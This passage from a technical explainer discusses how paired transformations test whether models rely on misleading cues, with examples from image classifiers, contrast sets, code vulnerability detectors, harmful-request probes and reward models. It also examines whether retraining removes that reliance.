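They also found the separating combinations and calculated J_original on the same 800 photographs, after reducing each description to up to 512 numbers. With so many numbers and so few images, some of the separation could be accidental, and even a harmless change might disturb it and be counted as damage. A tester could check for this by finding the combinations on one set of photographs, calculating the index on another, and seeing whether the five-pixel shift gives a value near zero.

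Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the transformations, models, images and features they used. Given those limits, the study is good evidence that the 2025 ranking depends on the method, but weaker evidence that texture comes first.

### When two gaps can be ranked

Two accuracy gaps can show which feature a model relies on more only if the two transformations remove comparable amounts of useful information. In the film reviews, deleting every exclamation mark removes all the information the marks carry about the label, while replacing one opinion word in each review leaves most of the opinion in place. If accuracy falls by 10 points in the first case and 3 in the second, the difference does not show that the model relies more on punctuation than on words.

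Two transformations with the same setting can differ in strength. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) compared tools that degrade images at severity levels from 1 to 5. Two of the tools offer a "Gaussian blur", but the same level produces visibly different amounts of blur in each. Becker and colleagues recommend publishing measurements of how far each altered image departs from the original. They warn that these measurements describe the distortion but don't predict how difficult the image will be to recognise. The measurements therefore can't settle the shape and texture dispute either.

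Another way to compare the two changes is by how much they lower human accuracy. In Burgert and colleagues' results, people kept 96.5% of their accuracy with the 3×3 shuffle and 97.9% with smoothed textures, so the two changes harmed their performance about equally. The standard ResNet-50 kept 83.2% and 79.5%, which suggests that it relies slightly more on texture. EfficientNet kept 87.0% and 89.2%, which suggests that it relies slightly more on shape. Neither feature clearly dominates by this measure. However, people scored close to perfect in both conditions, so their accuracy can only roughly show whether the changes are equally harmful. People also rely on some features more than others, and removing one they rarely use will barely lower their accuracy, however much information is lost.

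Comparing two models under the same transformation is safer, because both are then tested on the same images. The rise from 28% to 62% between the two versions of ResNet-50 shows that modern training made the network much less sensitive to this shuffle, and this holds whether or not shape matters more than texture. Burgert and colleagues add that some modern training methods alter images in ways that resemble shuffling, so part of the improvement may come from training on similar images.

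Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, used both kinds of test to compare an ordinary network with one trained to imitate a network that had learned from event-camera data. Event cameras record changes in brightness, so they capture outlines better than surfaces. The imitating network followed shape more often on the conflict images, and its accuracy fell more steeply as the shuffled pieces became smaller. Kihara and colleagues describe the first result as a shift in preference, not as proof that the network relies less on texture, and treat the two tests as complementary.

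Vision transformers, a newer type of model, also differ from the networks of 2018. They divide an image into patches and can relate distant patches directly. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), randomising textures did not impair the performance of several such models on a test of separating objects from their backgrounds. The paper concludes that shape is enough for this task but does not rule out that the models also use texture. At the fixed settings, Jiang and colleagues' five transformers kept an average of about 84% of their accuracy under both blur and distortion, while the convolutional networks kept 68% and 72% respectively.

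### Reliance on a legitimate feature

Even a fair ranking wouldn't show that a model uses the wrong feature. When Xiao and colleagues put a dog on a random background, they changed something irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog, but texture is often relevant to an object's class. Stripes help to identify a zebra, for example, and Burgert and colleagues found unusually little reliance on local shape in classes including zebra, corn and stone wall.

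They also trained separate ResNet-50 models on several kinds of specialist images. Models for satellite photographs relied more on texture than models for everyday objects did, probably because fields and residential areas look like repeated patterns from above. Models for most of the medical collections were much less accurate without colour, which doctors also use when they examine skin or stained tissue. Reducing either dependence could make the classifier worse.

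Strongly suppressing a feature can also remove the evidence needed to identify the label. People lost almost a quarter of their accuracy on the 6×6 shuffle. Some of their mistakes may have come from seeing each picture for only a fifth of a second, but others probably occurred because the object was no longer recognisable. A model's error on such an image doesn't show that it relied on a misleading cue. To show that, the tester needs a reason why texture will be unreliable in use. For example, the classifier may also have to recognise line drawings. The tester then has to test the model on images of that kind.

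## Adding edits that change the correct label

As in the film review example, a model that always answers "positive" passes every label-preserving test. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use this extreme case to argue that testers must also check whether a model responds to changes that alter the correct label. A model good enough to release may still ignore some of the evidence it should use.

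The remedy is to add a second set of pairs, made with label-changing edits. If a model passes a pair by being right on both versions, there are four possible outcomes for each example:

| Label-preserving pair | Label-changing pair | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The answer follows the label under these two edits. Other edits might still reveal a fault. |
| Pass | Fail | The model ignores a change that matters. It may always give the same answer, or use a cue that neither edit altered. |
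| Fail | Pass | The model responds to the relevant content, but also to the suspected cue or to a side effect of the edit. |
| Fail | Fail | The model may use the suspected cue instead of the relevant content. |

A model that is wrong on the original version fails both pairs automatically, so the tester should count those examples separately.

Of the 50 film reviews that contain exclamation marks, 40 are positive and 10 are negative. The label-preserving edit deletes the mark. The label-changing edit reverses the opinion and keeps the mark, so "A great film!" becomes "A dreadful film!" The model that uses meaning makes ten of its errors on sarcastic reviews in this group, and it misclassifies these reviews in every version.

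| Model | Original accuracy | Marks deleted | Opinion reversed | Passes, marks deleted | Passes, opinion reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the meaning | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Always answers "positive" | 80% | 80% | 20% | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Answers "positive" only if it finds both praise and a mark | 100% | 20% | 100% | 10 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Uses only the marks | 80% | 20% | 20% | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

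Reversing the opinion distinguishes the first two models, which deleting the marks can't do. But if reversal were the only test, the third model would look perfect.

The second edit works only because it leaves the exclamation mark in place. Someone turning praise into a complaint might write "A dreadful film." with a full stop. The model that uses only the marks would then answer "negative" and pass the test on all 40 positive reviews.

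### Excessive invariance

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) distinguished between two faults in image classifiers, which can be too sensitive to irrelevant changes or not sensitive enough to relevant ones. To demonstrate the second fault, they built a network that discards no information about the image, so running it backwards from its final numbers recovers the original. Only 1,000 of those numbers, one for each ImageNet class, determine the network's answer.

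They took these 1,000 numbers from one picture and all the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first. The network's error rate on ordinary test images was 29.5%, similar to that of standard networks of the time. A search for matching images produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary ResNet.

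Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the fault partly to the usual training objective, which trains a network to predict the label but not to use all the evidence. If fur texture is enough to identify the cats in the training data, also learning their shape would do little to improve the network's predictions on that data. The researchers constructed the images from the network's internal numbers, so the experiment shows that such failures exist but not how often they would occur in use.

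Making a model less sensitive to irrelevant changes can also make it ignore relevant ones. One example in the 2019 study is a program that reads handwritten digits after rounding every pixel to black or white. Slight changes in shade no longer affect its answer, but some pairs of images that people read as different digits become identical after rounding.

### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a practical method for testing language models. A contrast set consists of slightly edited versions of one test example, usually with a different correct label. Researchers who knew each task well wrote the edits by hand for ten datasets, without checking how any model responded. Most edits took one to three minutes. The main score is strict accuracy, which they call "contrast consistency".

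These are some of the results, for models from around 2019:

| Task | Original score | Score on edited examples | Right on the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Whether a statement supports or opposes a claim | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Whether a sentence is true of two pictures | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

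The last task uses sentences such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders." Here "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". If the program's success on one version were unrelated to its success on the other, it would get both right about 30% of the time. It did so only 17.3% of the time, which suggests that it often kept the same answer regardless of what followed "with". The scores imply that it was right on exactly one version in about three quarters of the 150 pairs.

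Lower scores might also mean that the edited examples were harder. To check, Gardner and colleagues had researchers who hadn't written the edits answer at least 100 original questions and their edited versions for each of four collections. On film reviews, people's accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, compared with 9.6 for the model, so difficulty explains little of the model's loss. On Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell who or what a passage refers to, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so harder questions may explain some of the model's loss.

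### Changing the label and nothing else

A label-changing edit has to alter something relevant, but it often alters misleading cues too. In one film review from the contrast sets, several phrases were replaced to change the label from negative to positive, including "promising" with "perfect". A model that only counts favourable and unfavourable words might label both versions correctly.

Gardner and colleagues recommend small edits that preserve the original's incidental patterns. They explain that such edits are hard to automate because a program usually must already be able to do the task to identify which change will reverse the answer. A label-preserving edit of the same size is a useful addition. If "a great film" becomes "a dreadful film" in one pair, it could become "a superb film" in another. A model that changes its answer in both cases may be responding to any word replacement.

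An edit meant to change the correct label can also fail to change it. In their 2019 study of handwritten digits, Jacobsen and colleagues used a program to make each digit resemble a different one, then had 40 people say what they saw. People's most common answer changed for 55% of the images when the program could change a limited number of pixels by any amount, and for 21% when it could change every pixel slightly. Without people's answers, a model that correctly kept its original answer on the other images would have counted as insensitive.

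On the successful edits of the first kind, an ordinary model agreed with people 54% of the time. Three models designed to resist such pixel changes agreed 58%, 47% and 38% of the time. Two of the three did worse than the ordinary model, as expected from the paper's argument, but the comparison used only about 55 images.

### Vulnerable functions and their repairs

Security repairs in software projects are a natural source of label-changing edits, because a repair should turn vulnerable code into safe code. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) used such repairs to make VulnPatchPairs, a collection of 26,200 C functions. Half are the functions labelled vulnerable in Devign, and the other half are the same functions after repair.

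After training on ordinary Devign data, six detectors, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder, averaged 65.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set but 43.4% on the pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

An average below 50% means more than a failure to notice the repairs. A detector that gives both versions the same answer is right on exactly one of them. If c is the share of pairs it gets right on both versions and r the share it gets wrong on both, its accuracy is

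½ + (c − r)/2

Three of the six detectors scored between 50% and 53%, close to the 50% a detector would get by giving both versions of each function the same answer. The other three scored 41.4%, 34.2% and 29.4%. At 29.4%, CodeBERT must have called the vulnerable version safe and the repaired version vulnerable in at least 41% of pairs, so it responded to a difference between the versions, but in the wrong direction. One possible cause is formatting, which might differ between the versions because the vulnerable functions came from Devign and the repaired ones came directly from the projects.

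Looking only at F1 would have hidden the failure of another detector, CoTexT. Its accuracy fell from 67.3% to 50.3%, but its F1 rose from 0.635 to 0.667, the score a model gets by labeling every function vulnerable.

The labels are also unreliable. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable and confirmed 68. In a more thorough study, *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) confirmed only 47 of 100 from Devign. Many of the rest came from changes that were not security repairs, or were functions that developers had adjusted to fit a repair elsewhere. If only 47% of the functions labelled vulnerable really were, a perfect detector would call both versions safe in the other 53% of pairs. It would be marked correct on both versions in only 47% of pairs, and its measured accuracy would be 73.5%.

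Risse and colleagues also found 151 truly vulnerable functions across three collections, and in no case was the function alone enough to confirm the flaw. For example, a function that divides by one of its inputs is dangerous only if another part of the program can pass it a zero. A detector that gives both versions the same answer may therefore lack the information it needs, rather than be relying on a misleading cue. The better evidence for misleading cues is that a simple classifier using only word counts scored about as well as the leading detectors on the ordinary test sets.

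### Language models on the same test

Language models much newer than the six detectors also do poorly on these pairs. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, on 200 pairs from VulnPatchPairs. The models got both versions right in only 8% to 15% of pairs.

That figure needs a baseline. A model that calls each function vulnerable with probability p, without looking at it, will get both versions right in p(1 − p) of pairs and both wrong equally often. With p = 0.5, each share is 25%. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share wrong on both from the share right on both, which gives zero for any such model. These are some of their results on a separate set of 1,000 pairs:

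| Model | Right on both | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Wrong on both | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 |

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8 but also got far more backwards. All four did better than the baseline, but for 37 of the 68 models tested on these pairs, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

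Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained linear probes on the models' internal activity to pick out the vulnerable version in each pair. On pairs of nearly equal length, the probes reached a median accuracy of 78%, while the models' own answers were close to chance. But the probes had apparently learned to detect added code more than security, so this gap is weak evidence that the models contain information about security that their answers don't reflect. Repairs usually add code, and the repaired version was the longer one in 87.5% of all pairs. On the 125 pairs where the repair removed code, the probes' median accuracy was only 55%.

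Giving models more of the program seems to help. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a repaired function that GPT-4o still labeled vulnerable because a memory request might fail. A helper function makes the request and stops the program if it fails, but GPT-4o wasn't given the helper's code. When Li and colleagues supplied surrounding code for 2,000 pairs, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 67% accuracy. Their scoring also used a language model to judge whether the explanations identified the right flaw, so the figure isn't directly comparable with scores based only on the answers.

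*Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (2025) found that agents, which can use tools to investigate the code, were better at telling vulnerable code from its repaired version than models answering directly. Most agents called both versions vulnerable in about 35% to 50% of pairs, compared with 40% to 95% for models without tools. *PatchCon* (November 2026) still describes this task as challenging.

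### Probes for harmful requests

Some developers use probes to detect harmful requests to a language model. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether such probes recognise harm or only the usual phrasing of harmful requests. They trained each probe on a collection of harmful requests and a collection of ordinary ones. They then used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes' accuracy fell by 63 to 91 percentage points across three language models and several collections.

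The correct label for the altered requests is "harmless", so an accuracy of 8%, the lowest in the study, means the probe still classified 92% of them as harmful. If the tester had kept "harmful" as the correct label, the same 8% would mean the probe had classified 92% of them as harmless. The paper is not always clear about which label it counts as correct, and one caption says that the probes "maintain high accuracy" on the altered requests.

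Because the correct label changed, the fall is not a gap in the sense of a label-preserving test. It shows that the probes often failed to respond when the harm disappeared. Wang and colleagues added a label-preserving step by having GPT-4o reword the harmless requests without changing what they asked. These are the results for one collection:

| Language model | Original test data | Harmless content, same structure | Harmless content, reworded |
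|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The correct label stays "harmless" between the last two columns, but many answers change. The probes therefore failed both kinds of test, which is strong evidence that they relied on the form of the requests.

This doesn't prove that the probes relied on sentence structure. GPT-4o was also instructed to choose replacement words that looked or sounded like the originals, so the altered requests kept more than their grammar. Rewording then changed vocabulary, phrasing and possibly length together. Individual words evidently mattered too, because in a separate check the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

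The training data may be partly responsible. If all the harmful requests come from one collection and all the harmless ones from another, a probe can separate them by style, and training does little to make it learn anything else. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, instead trained probes on XSTest, a collection in which alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless requests. On types of request left out of training, the probes' AUC was between 0.88 and 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier, so they had learned more than word choice.

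Much of that advantage disappeared on requests from another source, where the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A test with only ordinary instructions as its harmless examples would have missed most of these false alarms.

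## Testing whether retraining removed the reliance

When a paired test shows that a model relies on a misleading cue, developers usually add transformed examples to the training data, with their original labels, and retrain the model. When they repeat the test, they usually find a smaller gap. The model may have stopped using the cue, or it may only have learned to handle that one transformation.

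Suppose a developer retrains the film-review model that relies on exclamation marks, using the original reviews plus copies with the marks deleted. The result might be a model that always goes by the words. It might also be a model that goes by the words when it finds no exclamation mark, but still answers "positive" whenever it finds one. If the words give the right answer for 80% of reviews, with errors spread evenly, the two models score as follows:

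| Exclamation marks | Always uses the words | Uses the words only if there is no mark |
|---|---|---|
| As first collected | 80% | 80% |
| Deleted everywhere | 80% | 80% |
| On negative reviews only | 80% | 40% |

Both models have a gap of zero on the test that exposed the original fault. One of them still relies on the marks, but this shows only when the marks are moved to the negative reviews, a change that was not part of the training.

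### Training on one change and testing on another

Risse and Böhme, who built VulnPatchPairs, also devised a procedure for detectors of vulnerable code that separates these two outcomes. They call it Algorithm 1, and it needs a list of label-preserving transformations:

1. Train a detector on the original code and record its score on the original test set.
2. Apply one transformation to the test set and score the same detector again.
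3. Apply that transformation to the training set as well, train a new detector, and score it on the transformed test set.
4. Score the new detector on test sets made with each of the other transformations.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every transformation, then average the losses from each step separately.

All the losses are measured from the score in step 1. Here is an invented example with three transformations:

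| Training code | Original test code | Renamed | Unused code added | Parameters reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 66% | 60% | 63% |
| Renamed | 69% | 69% | 59% | 63% |
| Unused code added | 69% | 65% | 68% | 62% |
| Parameters reordered | 69% | 65% | 58% | 67% |

Without retraining, the detector loses 4, 10 and 7 points, an average of 7. When the training and test code have gone through the same change, it scores 69%, 68% and 67%, an average loss of 2 points. Retraining therefore restores 5 of the 7 points, or 71%. When the changes differ, the six scores average 62%, a loss of 8 points, 14% more than without retraining.

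Risse and Böhme used 11 transformations, including renaming or reordering a function's parameters and inserting comments, white space or code that never runs. The eleventh applied one of the other ten to each function at random. They tested six detectors on Devign, scored by accuracy, and on VulDeePecker, another collection of C and C++ code, scored by F1. These are the average changes in points, with F1 multiplied by 100:

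| Transformed code | Devign | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|
| In the test set only | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| In both sets, same change | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| In both sets, different changes | −3.2 | −5.9 |

The paper reports that matching changes restored 69.0% of the lost performance on Devign and 66.2% on VulDeePecker, while different changes increased the loss by 30.2% and 77.5%, respectively. These percentages are relative to the loss in the top row, so the 30.2% on Devign is an additional loss of about 0.7 points of accuracy.

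The 77.5% figure also overstates the effect on VulDeePecker, where the average loss grew by 37%, from 4.3 to 5.9 points. The published percentages appear to be averages of the six detectors' individual ratios. Averaging those ratios reproduces both Devign figures exactly, though the rounded VulDeePecker results give only a rough match. This method gives a lot of weight to detectors that had lost very little, such as CoTexT, whose loss more than tripled from 0.6 to 2.0 points. The two detectors with the largest losses, GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa, did slightly better after mismatched training than with no retraining.

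The main result is that training on a different change restored none of the lost accuracy on average. The evidence that it made the detectors more sensitive is weaker, because Algorithm 1 never scores the retrained detectors on the original test set. In the invented example, they score 69% on that set and 62% on mismatched changes. This 7-point gap is the same as before retraining, so the extra point they lost reflects a general loss of accuracy. Something similar could have happened in the experiment, since Algorithm 1 replaces the whole training set with transformed code instead of adding to it.

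A mismatched test may also measure reliance on a different cue. If a detector trained on renamed code fails when someone inserts unused code, it still has a weakness, but it may have stopped relying on names. To check whether it has, the tester needs to change the names in a way that training didn't, such as with the opposite-class names that Rahman and colleagues used. Risse and Böhme mention earlier experiments that trained models with one renaming method, tested them with another, and did find an improvement.

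Detectors also recovered part of the lost accuracy when Risse and Böhme trained them on a random mixture of all the transformations except the one used in the test. They had expected this because their list contains groups of similar transformations, such as several ways of adding comments. Leaving out one way of adding comments while training on another is an easier test than leaving out all of them.

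### Evidence from 2026

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows the same limit in images. Further training on 10,000 blurred photographs raised a vision transformer's accuracy on new blurred photographs from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%, but hardly changed its accuracy on photographs with random noise. Training on noisy photographs likewise improved accuracy on noisy photographs but not on blurred ones. Neither kind of training had much effect on accuracy on unaltered photographs. The test used 1,000 images, which is enough to rule out a large improvement on the change the model wasn't trained on, but not an improvement of a percentage point or two.

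He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, trained models to represent a program and its rewritten versions similarly. The rewrites included renaming variables, converting loops and reversing if-statements. On transformed test sets, scores improved for every model and dataset, by a median of 8.1 points for finding programs that do the same thing and 3.6 points for classifying programs by the problem they solve. However, the training recovered less than half of the performance lost to the transformations.

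He and colleagues left C and C++ out of this additional training, and the benefit still carried over to them. This is good evidence that the benefit extends to new programming languages, but little evidence that it extends to new kinds of edit, because the test sets combined the same rewriting rules as the training data. The researchers accordingly claim invariance only to that family of changes.

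### How much transformed data to add

Retraining may also fail because the training data contains too few transformed examples, or so many that the model does worse on untransformed ones. One experiment replaced nouns with synonyms in MNLI and SNLI, a similar collection of sentence pairs, and varied the share of transformed training pairs from none to all in seven steps.

The researchers trained five versions of each model at each share, using BERT, ALBERT, XLNet and two sizes of RoBERTa. They compared each version's accuracy on the original and transformed test sets, and concluded that a model was not invariant if accuracy differed significantly for at least one of its five versions after a Bonferroni correction. They ran 70 such tests across five models, seven shares and two collections, and found a difference in 69. The exception was BERT on SNLI when all the training pairs had synonyms.

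In most cases, accuracy was lower on the transformed set, even though the training data contained the same kind of edit. The researchers suggest that the models developed the reliance during pretraining, when they learned from large amounts of unlabelled text, and that further training on examples can't fully remove it.

Faulty edits could also produce this result. The program turned "light jean jacket" into "visible light denim jacket", and it replaced "soccer" with "association football" in a pair where the other sentence mentioned football. If an edit removes the evidence for a label or changes the correct answer, no share of transformed training data will close the gap. The tests also used about 9,800 and 19,600 sentence pairs, so they could detect gaps too small to matter in use. Some difference usually remained, but retraining may still have reduced it.

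### Reward models under 28 changes

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion about unfamiliar changes. It tested reward models, whose scores developers use to train language models or to choose the best of several answers. It started from RewardBench, a test in which each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. Ranking accuracy is the share of items where the reward model scores the better answer higher, so guessing would give 50%.

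One study altered the items in 28 ways and measured how much ranking accuracy fell. Ranking accuracy depends on the order of the answers rather than their scores, so it can be used even when a change affects quality. For example, quotation marks around an answer might justify a lower score, but if both answers have them, the better one should still rank higher.

These are some results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the ten reward models in the study:

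| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and answers | 91% | 92% |
| Typing errors with neighbouring keys | 91% | 87% |
| Paraphrase | 91% | 75% |
| Look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic "е" | 90% | 59% |
| Formats of correct and incorrect maths answers exchanged | 95% | 73% |
| Better code marked "bad", worse code marked "good" | 93% | 22% |
| Each piece of code followed by the other, which never runs | 93% | 15% |

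The fall for maths answers suggests that the models relied on format. In RewardBench, the better solution always puts its result in a box, and the worse one always puts it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model can rank many of these pairs correctly by format alone. Exchanging the formats makes that cue favour the wrong answer. The "good" and "bad" comments also contradict the correct ranking, and with them the ten models' accuracy ranged from 10% to 63%. The paraphrase result is less clear, because Wu and colleagues had a language model write the paraphrases and checked only a small number by hand.

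They then trained a new reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. Let R be the reward model, x the prompt, y an answer, y′ its paraphrase and s the score in the training data. For each example, training minimised

(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, y′))²

The first term penalises errors in the score. The second penalises any difference between the two versions' scores, and α sets its weight (10 in the main experiments). For comparison, they also trained a model on each paraphrase as an extra example with the same target, replacing the second term with (R(x, y′) − s)².

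| Items | Training | Original accuracy | Transformed accuracy | Fall, paraphrase | Fall, other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Chat | Consistency | 90.5% | 82.6% | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Difficult chat | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| Difficult chat | Consistency | 66.4% | 57.7% | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 | 9.1 |
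| Safety | Consistency | 78.9% | 73.1% | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 | 21.9 |
| Reasoning | Consistency | 84.9% | 69.1% | 5.5 | 16.6 |

In all four groups, consistency training reduced the performance drop caused by other kinds of changes, even though it used only paraphrases. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples also helped, but less. For difficult chat, the drop from other changes was 8.9 points after consistency training and 13.3 points after adding the paraphrases as ordinary examples.

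A gap can shrink because accuracy rises on the transformed set or because it falls on the original set, and here both happened. On safety items, the model trained for consistency was less accurate than the standard model on both sets, and its gap shrank only because it lost more accuracy on the originals. Retraining did help in the other three groups, where accuracy on the transformed items rose by 3.2 to 4.3 points.

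Wu and colleagues argue that the original scores may partly reflect overfitting to RewardBench, in which case losing some of that accuracy would matter less. They also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers from a language model. Answers picked by the model trained for consistency won up to 59% of comparisons against those picked by the standard model. This is encouraging, but the judge was Llama 3 70B, which also wrote the training paraphrases and may have preferred answers in a similar style.

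Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained reward models on pairs in which a language model had made an answer better or worse in one relevant respect, such as factual accuracy, to teach the reward models to respond to it. They also put pairs of answers under unrelated questions and labelled each pair a tie, to discourage the models from ranking answers by style. One model trained this way did better than the comparison models on 21 of 23 reWordBench changes, although its training included none of them.

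Much of that advantage came from the model being better overall. Its ranking accuracy fell by a relative 19.8% from the original to the transformed items, compared with 21.5% for a model trained with an earlier method. Because the original items weren't public, Srivastava and colleagues had to reconstruct the test from the paper and correspondence with its authors, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues.

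### Why the two studies differ

Risse and Böhme found no benefit from training on a different change from the one tested, while Wu and colleagues found a substantial benefit. A likely reason is that they trained on different kinds of changes. Inserting a comment into every function alters the code in much the same way each time, so a detector can learn to ignore the comment. Paraphrasing changes the vocabulary, word order and length of each answer differently, which makes it harder to learn to ignore only the changes seen in training. Training on a mixture of code changes led to a partial recovery, which fits this explanation.

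Wu and colleagues also kept the original answers in the training data and directly penalised differences between versions. The penalty can't explain all of the improvement, because adding paraphrases as ordinary examples also helped.

The studies also measure success differently. Risse and Böhme compare a retrained detector's score with the original detector's score on unaltered code, while Wu and colleagues compare each reward model with its own score on unaltered items. If Wu and colleagues had instead used the standard model's original score as the baseline, as in Algorithm 1, the loss on safety items would have grown from about 9 to 11.5 points after consistency training. The loss would still have shrunk in the other three groups, for example from 15.3 to 11.0 points for chat. The baseline therefore explains only some of the disagreement. The studies also used different models and tasks,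 and no experiment has yet applied both training methods to the same models and changes.

### What invariance provides on other data

A developer usually wants a model to ignore a cue so that it will work on data where the cue no longer accompanies the label. Veitch and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.2) that, under certain conditions, the model with the lowest average loss on the training data among those counterfactually invariant to the cue also has the lowest average loss of any invariant model on the new data. Loss here means squared error or cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the correct label a low probability.

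The new data must have the same causal relationships and the same proportion of each label as the training data. Only the non-causal link between cue and label may change. That link can come from confounding, where something else influences both, or from selection, where the way people collected the data favoured certain combinations. One of these must also be true:

- The label influences the input, as when a film reviewer's opinion shapes the text.
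- The input influences the label, there may be selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
- The input influences the label, there may be confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the part of the input that the cue doesn't affect makes a separate, additive contribution to the label.

"Purely spurious" means that, given the cue and the part of the input the cue doesn't affect, the rest of the input adds no information about the label.

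The theorem compares invariant models only with each other. It doesn't guarantee that the chosen model will do as well on the new data as on the old, or that it will beat a model that uses the cue.

Ignoring a cue can lower accuracy on data where the cue still predicts the label. The film-review model that uses exclamation marks only for ambiguous reviews scored 96% on the original set and 80% when the marks always pointed to the wrong label. A version that ignored the marks would have to guess on the ambiguous reviews and would score about 90% on both sets. For this model, ignoring the marks helps only where they are wrong more often than right.

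Invariance can also discard information that is useful everywhere. If enthusiastic reviewers write in more detail, a model that predicts the helpfulness of product reviews and is invariant to enthusiasm must ignore that extra detail, even if readers value it on every website. Veitch and colleagues prove that, for this reason, the best invariant model does not always have the best worst-case performance on new data.

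They trained BERT to predict whether product reviews were helpful, using data in which only 30% of the positive reviews counted as helpful. When 80% of the positive reviews in a test set were helpful, the standard model did worse than guessing. Models penalized for giving different average predictions to positive and negative reviews did better on the new data but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. The right penalty depends on whether the text influences the label or the label influences the text. In a task where the label influenced the text, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to changes in sentiment.

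This training didn't use any edited reviews, so swapping positive and negative adjectives afterwards was still a new test for the model. If a model has been trained on transformed examples, the tester has to deliberately choose a test that differs from that training.

Retraining can also reduce the accuracy of models that write programs. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) retrained these models on instructions with typing errors, synonyms or rewritten sentences. The models usually became less sensitive to altered instructions, but their success rate on unaltered tasks was typically 1% to 3% lower than after training on clean data.

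### Holding back changes and a final set

To find out whether a repair works beyond the changes used in training, the tester has to keep some changes out of the training data:

1. Divide the source examples into training, development and final sets before editing them. All versions of a review belong in the same set. Otherwise the model may recognise a test review from a copy it saw in training.
2. Group the transformations by what they alter. Inserting a short comment and inserting old code as a comment belong to the same family, even if different programs make the edits.
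3. Retrain the model with one whole family held back, test it on that family, and repeat with each of the others. Keep the original examples in the training data.
4. Hold back a different edit to the suspected cue as well. If the training data has exclamation marks deleted, for example, test the model with the marks moved to negative reviews.
5. Train a comparison model for the same length of time without the transformed examples. Score both models on the original set, on the changes used in training and on those held back. Include label-changing edits, because a model can also become consistent by ignoring evidence it needs.

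The fourth step tests whether the model still relies on the suspected cue. The third step tests whether the repair also protects against other kinds of change, which is a broader claim. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other, so the tester should report the results separately.

Developers will use these test scores to choose between repairs, and the chosen repair's score will usually be too high, just as the largest of many measured gaps is usually an overestimate. Choosing when to stop training can have the same effect. Risse and Böhme, for example, compared detectors by each one's highest test accuracy across ten rounds of training.

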